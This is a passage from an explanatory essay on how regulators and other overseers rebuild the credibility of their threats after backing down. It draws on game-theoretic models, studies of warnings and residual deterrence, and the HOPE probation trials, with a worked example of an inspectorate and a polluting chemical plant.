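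The manager will then consider whether the minister can take the decision back. If she can, the chance of intervention is still the old 21%. At his usual gain, he complies if he thinks there is even a 6% chance that the authority will keep control. When a rush order raises his threshold to 57%, he complies only if he thinks that chance is above 52%. The authority's independence matters most when the temptation is greatest, which is also when the minister will be under most pressure to interfere. She can interfere without changing the law, by cutting the authority's budget or replacing its board.

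Companies have a similar problem. A chain store could hire managers on contracts that reward them for fighting rivals. But Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, point out that incentive contracts can usually be renegotiated, and rivals may suspect the owner of doing so. Once a rival has opened a shop, the owner would rather pay the manager to leave it alone than pay for a price war.

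If other people have the right to sue, a court can intervene even when the overseer does not. Suppose anglers sue after 60% of the violations that the inspectorate ignores, and win half the time. A violation then leads to closure 21% of the time through the inspectorate, and in 30% of the remaining cases through the court, or about 45% overall. At that risk, the manager complies unless he has an unusually profitable order. He now has to judge whether the anglers will sue and win, which doesn't depend on the inspectorate's record of retreats.

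This works only if he knows that the anglers have the right to sue, the money to do it and a way to find out about the discharge. Publishing the plant's monitoring data would help them find out. The arrangement fails if the plant can settle with the anglers, if judges narrow the right to sue, or if the legislature steps in after the judgment, as Congress did over the court-ordered plan for Los Angeles.

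### Preparing to act

All the devices so far make backing down worse or harder. An overseer can also make acting less painful. Suppose the inspectorate spends 1 in February on hiring trial lawyers and setting up a fund to pay the plant's workers during a closure. If this reduces the pain of closing the plant by 2.5, a reluctant inspectorate will prefer to close it. These are its payoffs after each of the steps it might take, counting what it spent beforehand:

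| Step before the deadline | Plant complies | Inspectorate closes the plant | Inspectorate backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another letter | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| A pledge with a penalty of 3 | 0 | −6 | −7 |
| Advertisements costing 1 | −1 | −7 | −5 |
| Preparations costing 1 | −1 | −4.5 | −5 |

The pledge costs the inspectorate least if the manager complies, but if he defies it, the inspectorate has to close the plant at full cost. The preparations always cost something, but they reduce the inspectorate's loss if they fail to convince him. With these numbers, the pledge is better if the chance of defiance is below 40%, and the preparations are better above that. An overseer with a record of backing down should expect to be disbelieved, so it will usually do better to prepare.

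In *Military Threats*, Slantchev makes a similar case for states. Calling up reservists or sending a fleet is expensive, but unlike an advertisement it also improves the state's chances if war comes. Slantchev concludes that such moves can persuade an opponent that a state is ready to fight, and can even make war less likely than other methods of coercion would. But they cannot be token gestures. Gunboats are unlikely to impress anyone unless they could make a difference in battle, and a powerful state may have to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to deserve.

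Token preparations fail because they still leave the inspectorate better off backing down. If the lawyers and the fund reduced the pain of closure by only 1.5, closing the plant would be worth −5.5 in total and backing down −5, so the inspectorate would spend its money and still back down. The manager therefore needs to see what the preparations would change on the day, as well as that they exist. He can learn very little from a van with the inspectorate's name on it parked outside the gates, but he can infer from a signed agreement to pay his workers' wages during a closure that the town will object less loudly.

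Quek's experiments offer some support for this kind of spending. He distinguishes sunk costs from reducible costs, which a party incurs in advance but partly recovers by following through. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low, while the other kinds he tested did so only when high.

Preparations lose their effect as the lawyers move to other cases and the wage fund runs down, so the manager may promise to comply and simply wait. Preparations can also commit the side making the threat too strongly. Slantchev warns that coercing an opponent by mobilising can be so expensive that leaders decide to settle the matter by force. He opens his book with the Russian statesman Sergei Witte, who said that prudent preparation, together with a wise policy, guaranteed that war would come only for the gravest reasons. Witte was talking about Russia's preparations just before its war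 with Japan in 1904.

### Commitments that the watched party cannot quite see

So far the manager has been able to check at least part of each device. Adolph and Wolfstetter studied what happens when he can't be sure of what he sees. They changed Kreps and Wilson's version of the chain-store game so that a tough overseer doesn't prefer to fight. It is tough only because it can commit at the start to a complete plan of action. The watched parties see the plan, but with a small chance of error.

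Even a small error makes the commitment worthless. In the only equilibrium, every watched party commits a violation and the overseer never intervenes, as in Selten's original paradox.

Suppose one inspectorate in five can sign an order to close a plant that it cannot withdraw, and the other four can only say that they have signed one. All five will say they have signed, so the plant's manager still thinks there is a 20% chance that the order is binding. This is below his threshold of 25%, so he violates. An inspectorate that had bound itself would then have to close the plant for a payoff of −6, when it could have let the violation pass for −4. It foresees this, so it does not sign.

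In the model, showing the manager the order doesn't help, even though one would expect it to. In equilibrium he already knows what an inspectorate that could bind itself would have signed, so if his copy is different, he assumes a copying error. The inspectorate can't change his mind by signing a different order, so it gains nothing by signing one that would hurt it to carry out.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Adolph and Wolfstetter assume that the overseer cannot commit itself to acting at random. They note that in a related game by the economist Kyle Bagwell, commitment can keep its value if random commitments are allowed. The manager also has to be certain what a bound inspectorate would choose. If a legislature had bound some inspectorates and not others, for reasons of its own, even a smudged copy of the law would help him tell which ones were bound.

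Despite these limits, a director's private assurance that she cannot back down is almost no evidence that she will intervene, because every director would give it. The manager should give more weight to a commitment he can check with someone outside the inspectorate, such as an entry in a court register or a contract with a third party who would complain if the inspectorate broke it.

### Binding oneself to a mistake

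A commitment strong enough to convince the manager may also force the inspectorate to do something foolish. Suppose that after the deadline is public, the town discovers that the plant makes the chlorine for its drinking water, so closing it would be worth −20. An inspectorate that had staked its director's job could still back down and lose the director, which is worth −7, but one bound by a law without exemptions would have to close the plant.

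A large penalty is therefore safer than an unbreakable commitment. Here, any penalty between 2 and 16 makes the inspectorate close the plant in the ordinary case and leave it open in the disastrous one. Written exemptions can have the same effect, provided that an outsider can check whether they apply and the plant can't deliberately trigger them.

The danger is greater if both sides can commit themselves. The manager might sign a delivery contract that costs him 7 if he cuts production to meet the limit, but nothing if the authorities close the plant. Complying is now worth −7 to him and closure −6, so he violates the limit even if he is certain that the inspectorate will act. If the inspectorate has also committed itself to closing the plant, the plant closes and both sides end up with −6. In Fearon's theory, wars can begin this way, when both governments commit themselves before either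 knows how determined the other is.

This may be why governments so rarely make commitments of this sort. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a government to anything new. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and when they did issue a clear ultimatum, they had nearly always already decided to fight. An overseer that is equally vague can still back down, but the party it watches will know that.

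### Assuring the watched party

A stronger threat can also make the overseer's assurances harder to believe. For example, an inspectorate that has made closures easy may appear to want them.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises to stop after the other side complies less believable, because a powerful state can easily make another demand. They argue that this helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states. In 2002 and 2003 the American government demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. Muammar Gaddafi asked for such a promise before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and apparently got it. In 2011 the United States intervened against his government,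 which probably made later promises of this kind harder to believe.

The three researchers tested the argument in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis. China was threatening to harass American forces unless the United States recognised China's claim to islands that Japan administers. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others read that it had later demanded more from Vietnam.

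Participants who read that China had kept the agreement were about 13% less willing to resist its demand. They found its threat no less believable, so they did not see its restraint as weakness. Participants who read that China had the stronger military in the region believed its threat more and its promise less. The effect on the promise was about half as large, and on balance they became more willing to give way. A country that keeps pressing its neighbour also looks more aggressive in general, so participants may have been reacting to that as well as to a broken agreement.

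The anglers' lawsuits raise the credibility of closure to 45%, but the threat stops working if the manager sees more than about a 26% chance that the anglers will get the plant closed even if it complies. The inspectorate can't promise that they will leave a compliant plant alone, because it doesn't control them, so the law that lets them sue would have to protect any plant that meets its limit.

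The inspectorate can also bind itself not to tighten the limit, for example by issuing a permit that fixes it for five years and lets the plant claim damages if anyone lowers it sooner. A public promise alone would be weaker. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) adapts Tomz's experiment to test whether Americans would also punish a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. They did, but a later attempt to reproduce the result failed.

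An overseer that has backed down may have the advantage of being trusted not to punish those who comply. Cebul and colleagues point out that a state can be caught bluffing and still have a good reputation for keeping its agreements. The manager has seen the inspectorate fail to close a plant that broke the rules, but has never seen it close one that obeyed them. He may doubt that it will act, but he has little reason to fear that it will act unfairly. A river authority run by anglers would start without that record, and he might well expect it to ask for a lower limit every spring.

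## Rebuilding credibility with small interventions that are carried out

So far, the inspectorate has only been able to close the plant or do nothing on the day of a violation. It has backed down twice, partly because closing a whole plant is so drastic. It might have acted the first time if it had had a milder penalty, and it can still use milder penalties to rebuild its credibility.

### Dividing a large threat

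In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. The overseer can then act on the first few violations, which teaches the watched party to expect a response to later ones. He argued that even the first small threats are easier to believe, because the overseer has an obvious reason to teach a lesson early. For example, a government that receives foreign aid may not believe a donor's threat to end all of it, because a complete break would hurt both governments. But the donor can plausibly threaten to cut the aid a little each time the recipient misuses some of the money.

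Suppose each period in the earlier calculations is a year, and the inspectorate divides the next one into ten equal parts. If the plant violates its limit in one part, the inspectorate closes it for that part only. Every payoff is then a tenth as large, so a violation is worth 0.2 to the plant if nothing happens and −0.6 if the inspectorate acts. The manager's threshold is still 25%, and two closures still raise credibility from 21% to above that. With two closures, the inspectorate's payoff for the year is −1.2, compared with −4 if it tolerates every violation and −6 if it closes the plant for the whole year.

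Two short closures are weaker evidence of whether the inspectorate would order a long one, because a reluctant inspectorate would be much more willing to order short closures than long ones. But expecting another short closure is enough to make the manager comply. If he works out that even a reluctant inspectorate would gain by ordering two short closures, he may comply before the first.

Schelling added that both the violation and the punishment must be divisible. If a chemical plant takes a week to restart, nobody can close it for just a day. Each closure may also need its own court hearing. If a hearing costs the inspectorate more than 1.4, two short closures leave it worse off than doing nothing.

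The watched party can also break a rule in small steps. Schelling described a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. If cancelling the holiday were their only punishment, they would have no sensible way to respond when he first put his feet in.

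In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a similar routine, the "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency with only a drastic sanction is in a weak position, because firms know that using it is rarely politically possible.

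The lower steps can sometimes deter violations without the top one. If the plant would lose 0.7 at each of three lower steps, a violation worth 2 would leave it worse off, even if the manager is certain that the inspectorate will never close the plant. The pyramid therefore makes confrontations over closure rarer, but it does not rule them out. A manager with a rush order worth 8 would still gain by accepting the three penalties and could wait for the inspectorate to back down at the fourth step.

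According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), responsive enforcement depends on regulators acting predictably and proportionately. An inspectorate that has backed down twice isn't predictable yet, so it should begin with steps it is sure it can take every time.

### Punishing and then forgiving

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) explains why an agency should move back down the pyramid even though doing so can look like another retreat. It draws on two pollution cases in California. In one, a manufacturer and the local agency agreed on a change to the production process that cut emissions further than the legally required scrubber would have, and at lower cost. In the other, the firm fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it at minimal efficiency.

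Scholz used rough figures from these cases, and two imagined outcomes, to describe what he called the enforcement dilemma. The table gives the pollution removed each year and the firm's annual costs.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. In a single encounter, the firm therefore evades and the agency is strict, so they end up with 75 tons and $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

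When the two sides meet every year, they can do better if the agency's strategy is "at once vengeful and forgiving". The simplest such strategy is tit for tat, in which the agency is strict the year after the firm evades and flexible the year after it complies. A firm that evades saves $1 million this year. To regain flexible treatment, it has to comply next year while the agency is strict, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values next year's money at less than half of this year's.

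If the agency never relented, the firm would have no reason to start complying again. Under permanent strictness, evading costs the firm $3 million and complying costs $4 million, so the firm would keep evading and the agency would be stuck at 75 tons. Relenting after the firm complies isn't a retreat, because the firm has done what the agency demanded. Other firms can see the difference if the agency states its condition in advance and relents only when the violator has met it.

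Scholz also cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked in the American government's wartime Office of Price Administration. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule and about 5% would always disobey. The other 75% would comply only if they believed the government would punish the 5%. If he was roughly right, an overseer can influence most firms by reliably punishing the few that always disobey.

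### Prosecuting only those who ignore a warning

*The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) shows how an overseer can lose control altogether by prosecuting every violator, as it might want to do to restore its credibility after backing down. Nyborg and Telle had noticed that the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority usually sent violators a letter and prosecuted only if they still didn't comply. The authority hardly ever imposed severe sanctions, yet in most cases the letter seemed to be enough.

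In their numerical example, each of 1,000 firms can pay $20,000 a year to comply. The regulator catches every violator, but it has only $100,000 a year for prosecutions and spreads it evenly. Each dollar it spends on a case adds two dollars to the penalty. Eight violators would each pay $25,000, which is more than the cost of complying, but eleven would each pay only about $18,000. Firms expect next year's penalty to be the same as this year's. Once more than ten of them violate in one year, all 1,000 violate the next, and the penalty falls to $200.

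Firms can reach that point by accident. Suppose each firm intends to comply but has a 0.8% chance each year of violating by mistake. On average eight firms will violate each year, but there is an 18% chance in any given year that more than ten will. The regulator therefore has less than a 5% chance of keeping control for 15 years.

If the regulator warns each violator and prosecutes only those that still don't comply, a firm must make two mistakes in a row to face prosecution. This happens to about one firm every 16 years. The chance of losing control in a given year falls to less than two in a billion trillion.

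The letter works because the regulator prosecutes every firm that ignores it, which is feasible because so few do. Firms also have no reason to wait for a letter before complying, since a firm that complies late has to pay extra to prove it. If the inspectorate had sent its first letter under a policy like this, the plant would have faced prosecution on 1 March. To tell whether a regulator's warnings are empty, an outsider should look at the share of firms it punished among those that ignored a warning, not at the number of prosecutions it brought.

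Formal warnings without fines had no detectable effect on the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied. Regulators there fined so few violations that a mill had little reason to expect anything worse after a warning, which may help to explain the result.

Nyborg and Telle point out that warnings may not help if firms gain by delaying, if they can switch compliance on and off cheaply, or if the regulator is unlikely to catch them. The plant's manager, for example, might treat his solvent for a week after each letter and then stop. The model also takes the regulator's policy as given, so it can't explain why a reluctant regulator would prosecute even the few who persist, though it does show that warnings make prosecuting them much cheaper.

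Regaining control takes a far larger budget than keeping it. In a version of the example without mistakes, a budget of just over $10,000 keeps every firm compliant, and the regulator never has to spend it. Once all 1,000 firms are violating, the regulator needs more than $10 million to make them stop.

That figure assumes the regulator keeps spreading its money evenly. It could instead publish a list of firms and announce that it will spend the whole $100,000 on the first nine violators on the list. Each of those nine would face a penalty of about $22,000, so they would do better to comply. The regulator could then turn to the next nine. If the first nine didn't believe the announcement, the regulator could afford to prosecute them all.

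### Small, certain penalties on probation

A judge in Hawaii tried something similar with probationers, offenders who stay out of prison on conditions such as not using drugs. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that probation officers had been missing many violations, and that reporting one properly could take hours. Courts therefore punished few violations. This encouraged more of them, which made each one even less likely to be punished. When a judge did act, often after many violations, the offender might go to prison for months or years.

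In October 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a programme called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), with 35 probationers. At an opening hearing, he warned them that every violation would have consequences. They had to call a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. Anyone who failed a test usually had a hearing within 72 hours and went to jail for a few days.

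The programme made small punishments quick and easy to impose. Officers reported a violation on a two-page form, and the average hearing took less than seven minutes. New participants needed more attention than other probationers at first, but less after a month or two, because they broke the rules much less often. This allowed the programme to grow to 1,500 people over four years. Hawken and Kleiman concluded that such a programme has to start small, since a court that took on everyone at once couldn't punish every violation.

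Some judges at first gave longer jail terms than others, but the longer terms didn't reduce drug use any further. The chemical plant example suggests why certainty might matter more than severity. If the penalty is certain, a loss slightly greater than 2 is enough to deter a violation worth 2. If the penalty has only a 21% chance of being imposed, the loss has to be more than 9.5, and even closing the plant takes away only 8.

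Researchers then randomly assigned about 500 Hawaiian probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that after a year, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive, compared with 46% in the other group. HOPE participants missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23% for the other group, and courts sentenced them to about half as many days behind bars.

By early 2015, 28 American states were using HOPE or similar programmes. Meanwhile, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues were running a larger trial, which they describe in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018). Between 2012 and 2014 they randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, sets the main results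 beside those from Hawaii:

| | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four states, HOPE | Four states, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 26% | 22% |

The Hawaiian figures cover 12 months and the others 21. In the four states, the small difference in arrests could easily have been due to chance, and HOPE cost more than ordinary probation. A trial of a similar programme in Delaware, with 400 high-risk probationers, also found little difference, according to *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* (2016).

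Poor implementation probably doesn't explain why HOPE did better in Hawaii than elsewhere, because Lattimore and colleagues rated the implementation at the other sites good to excellent. *The implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* (2020) reports that HOPE clashed with the existing culture at one site but otherwise went smoothly. Straight Talk on Evidence suggests instead that HOPE may suit Hawaii's offenders or courts better than those elsewhere, or that the Hawaiian result may have been partly luck.

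Hawaii may also have had more room for improvement. Its ordinary probationers had a slightly higher arrest rate over 12 months than those in the four states did over 21 months. If offenders on the mainland already expected their courts to punish violations, HOPE had less credibility to restore there. The arrest figures don't measure what offenders expected, though. The revocation figures are also hard to interpret, because a programme that tests people more often will catch more violations even if behaviour doesn't change.

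A follow-up in Hawaii found smaller effects after 76 months, but by then about 35% of the comparison group had moved to HOPE. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* reports that the four-state trial's researchers cautioned against treating it as a final verdict on all such programmes.

Small, certain penalties worked in Hawaii but failed to reduce offending in most of the places that tested them, even with careful staff, so an overseer can't assume they will work everywhere. A few days in jail may not deter someone with an addiction, just as a small fine may not deter a firm with a large order to fill. Plant managers probably weigh gains and losses more deliberately than people addicted to methamphetamine, which is a reason to expect better results from firms, but these trials didn't test that.

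### How trust can return after a betrayal

Small penalties might change the manager's behaviour within a year, but his opinion of the inspectorate could take longer to recover. In Kreps and Wilson's model it never recovers, because a belief that has fallen to zero stays there. Phelan's *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006) gets a different result by letting the overseer's type change.

Phelan's overseer is a government that taxes its citizens. In each period, households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either takes the normal tax or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always takes the normal tax, while an opportunistic one can do either. After a confiscation, households know the government is opportunistic. But governments occasionally change type without anyone noticing, so by the next period there is a small chance that it has become trustworthy.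 If it then takes only the normal tax, households can come to think this more likely.

After a betrayal, an opportunistic government confiscates at random, just often enough to leave households undecided about producing. If households expected it to confiscate every time, a single period of restraint would make them almost certain that it had become trustworthy, so it would gain by pretending. Nor can it always show restraint, because households would trust it again at once and confiscating would do it no lasting harm. Because it sometimes holds back, each period without a confiscation is only modest evidence of a trustworthy government, and the share of households that produce grows gradually.

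Suppose households are willing to produce if the chance of confiscation is no more than 50%, and each type of government has a 5% chance per period of turning into the other. The normal tax is half of output, and the government values each period at 95% of the one before. Phelan's formulas then give these results:

| Periods of restraint since the betrayal | Chance that the government is trustworthy | Chance that an opportunistic one confiscates | Households that produce |
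|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 53% | 49% |
| 1 | 14% | 58% | 77% |
| 2 | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| 3 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Production recovers fully after three periods. An opportunistic government then has nothing more to gain by waiting, so it is certain to confiscate. A government that still shows restraint must be trustworthy, so the estimated probability of a trustworthy government rises from 59% to 95%. It stays below 100% only because the government could change type again. If an opportunistic government had only a 1% chance per period of becoming trustworthy, full recovery would take six periods instead of three.

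The inspectorate's type could change in a similar way. A new minister might privately promise to support closures, or the inspectorate's lawyers might find a stronger legal argument. Managers who think such changes sometimes happen should never treat a retreat as proof that the inspectorate will always back down.

However, in every period Phelan's government shows what it will do, whereas the inspectorate does so only when a plant commits a violation. The inspectorate's recovery therefore depends on how many violations it has acted on. Small penalties help too, because an inspectorate that can act on minor violations has more chances to show that it has changed.

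Phelan also notes that other equilibria are possible if households consider more than their current estimate. For example, they might refuse to produce for a fixed number of periods after a betrayal, however well the government behaves. How long trust takes to return may then depend partly on what people are used to.

### Why the effect of one conviction fades

An intervention can lose its effect even if the overseer never backs down again. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) studies a regulator that inspects in secret, much as the inspectorate does when it samples the river. Firms learn that it has been inspecting only when it convicts one of them. Its first inspection after a break costs more than later ones. For instance, the US Federal Trade Commission needed a new forensic laboratory and new experts when it began to pursue privacy offences by large companies in the late 2000s.

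After a conviction, firms know that the regulator has already paid these start-up costs and would have to pay them again if it stopped and restarted. They conclude that it is probably still inspecting, so fewer of them offend. But some still do, and an active regulator would catch them, so each period without a conviction makes firms less sure that inspections are continuing. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 60% chance that inspections are continuing, and that there is a 20% chance of an offence in each period. Their estimate falls to 49% after two periods without a conviction and to 33% after five. In the full model, offending rises as the estimate falls, until there is enough of it to make new inspections worthwhile.

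Without start-up costs, a conviction would have no lasting effect, because firms would have no reason to think inspections were more likely afterwards. With higher start-up costs, the effect lasts longer, but more firms offend in normal times. Suppose a conviction is worth 4 to the regulator, each period of inspection costs it 0.1, and it values each period at 90% of the one before. By Dilmé and Garrett's formula, the normal rate of offending is 2.5% if start-up costs are 0, 6.5% if they are 1, and 14% if they are 2. A regulator whose convictions deter firms for a long time may therefore be slow to start investigations.

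Another possible explanation is that people give too much weight to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of the British army in the First World War, in which executions of deserters seem to have slightly reduced desertion by English soldiers. Those soldiers had no good reason to react, since one execution did not make the army more likely to execute the next deserter.

Dilmé and Garrett contrast this with a police crackdown on parking violations and street crime in the Georgetown area of Washington. Over six months, arrests and fines rose sharply and crime fell modestly. Residents correctly believed that the police were catching more offenders, but they still believed it at least a month after the crackdown ended. Dilmé and Garrett attribute the delay to imperfect information. The delay fits their model, but it would also fit the theory that people overweight recent news.

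The effect of fines on the paper mills also faded, but those mills reported their own discharges, so they were probably more unsure about whether the regulator would fine anyone than about whether it was looking. In either case, an overseer rebuilding its credibility should plan more than one intervention and publicise each one. If it acts once and then does nothing more for two years, it may have to start again.

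In Phelan's model, a quiet period raises households' trust in the government because they can see that it could have taken their goods and didn't. A quiet period lowers the fear of inspection in Dilmé and Garrett's model, where firms see only that there has been no conviction, which is also what they would see if the regulator had stopped inspecting.

### When a new failure recalls an old one

Recovery may be harder after a second failure. In *Crisis and Correction*, Zhu, Manion and Rothschild (2025) analysed a national survey from China in 2018, the year of a vaccine scandal that the government then took steps to correct. The scandal reduced trust in the government across the country. The correction raised trust again among most people, but not in cities that had been through a similar crisis and correction in 2016. The researchers argue that people remember an earlier failure and that a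 similar one brings it back to mind.

Residents of those cities may also have been reasoning sensibly. They had already seen the government correct a failure and a similar failure follow, so a second correction was weaker evidence that things would change.

The survey measured citizens' trust in their government, not firms' fear of a regulator. If managers react similarly, though, a weaker programme that the inspectorate can keep up is safer than a stronger one that it might have to abandon. Suppose it orders three short closures, then runs out of money and ignores the next violation. When it starts again a year later, managers who watched the first attempt may take little notice of another three closures, even if newcomers are impressed. The University of York's *Rebuilding Regulatory Trust, but How?* (2026) notes that we still know surprisingly little about how regulators can repair trust.

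### Signs that credibility has returned

The violations can stop before the inspectorate's threat is credible again, because the manager complies even at 28% credibility when his gain from violating is at its usual level. The inspectorate can therefore see a recovery only when he has a strong reason to violate.

Suppose a rush order that raises the manager's threshold for complying to 57% arrives in one year out of five. If credibility is still 28%, he violates the limit only in those years, so there is a 64% chance that two years will pass without a violation. If credibility has recovered to 60%, he complies every year. An assessor who began with even odds on a recovery should therefore raise them only to 61% after two years without a violation. But if a rush order came in and the manager still kept within the limit, credibility can't be as low as 28%. So the assessor will learn more by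 checking the plant's order book for rush orders in those years than by only counting years without a violation.

Violations can also seem to stop because the overseer has stopped checking for them. The fall in positive drug tests in Hawaii was convincing partly because HOPE tested people about six times a month, compared with once a month on ordinary probation. If the inspectorate samples the river half as often, it will probably find fewer violations even when the plants discharge as much as before.

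Money the plants spend in advance is better evidence. A manager who orders a treatment unit in November expects the inspectorate to enforce the limit in March. The inspectorate can also look at how plants respond to its letters. If more of them comply before it imposes a penalty, and sooner than last year, they are taking the letters more seriously. It is a particularly good sign if plants that have never been penalised start to comply after a neighbour is penalised.

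These signs may show only that managers believe in the small penalties. An inspectorate that has reliably ordered one-week closures has given them little reason to expect a summer-long one. In Phelan's model, a government that holds back is most convincing when it has the most to gain by confiscating. Similarly, managers will learn most about the inspectorate when acting would hurt it most, for example if the town's largest employer has ignored every smaller penalty and an election is a month away.
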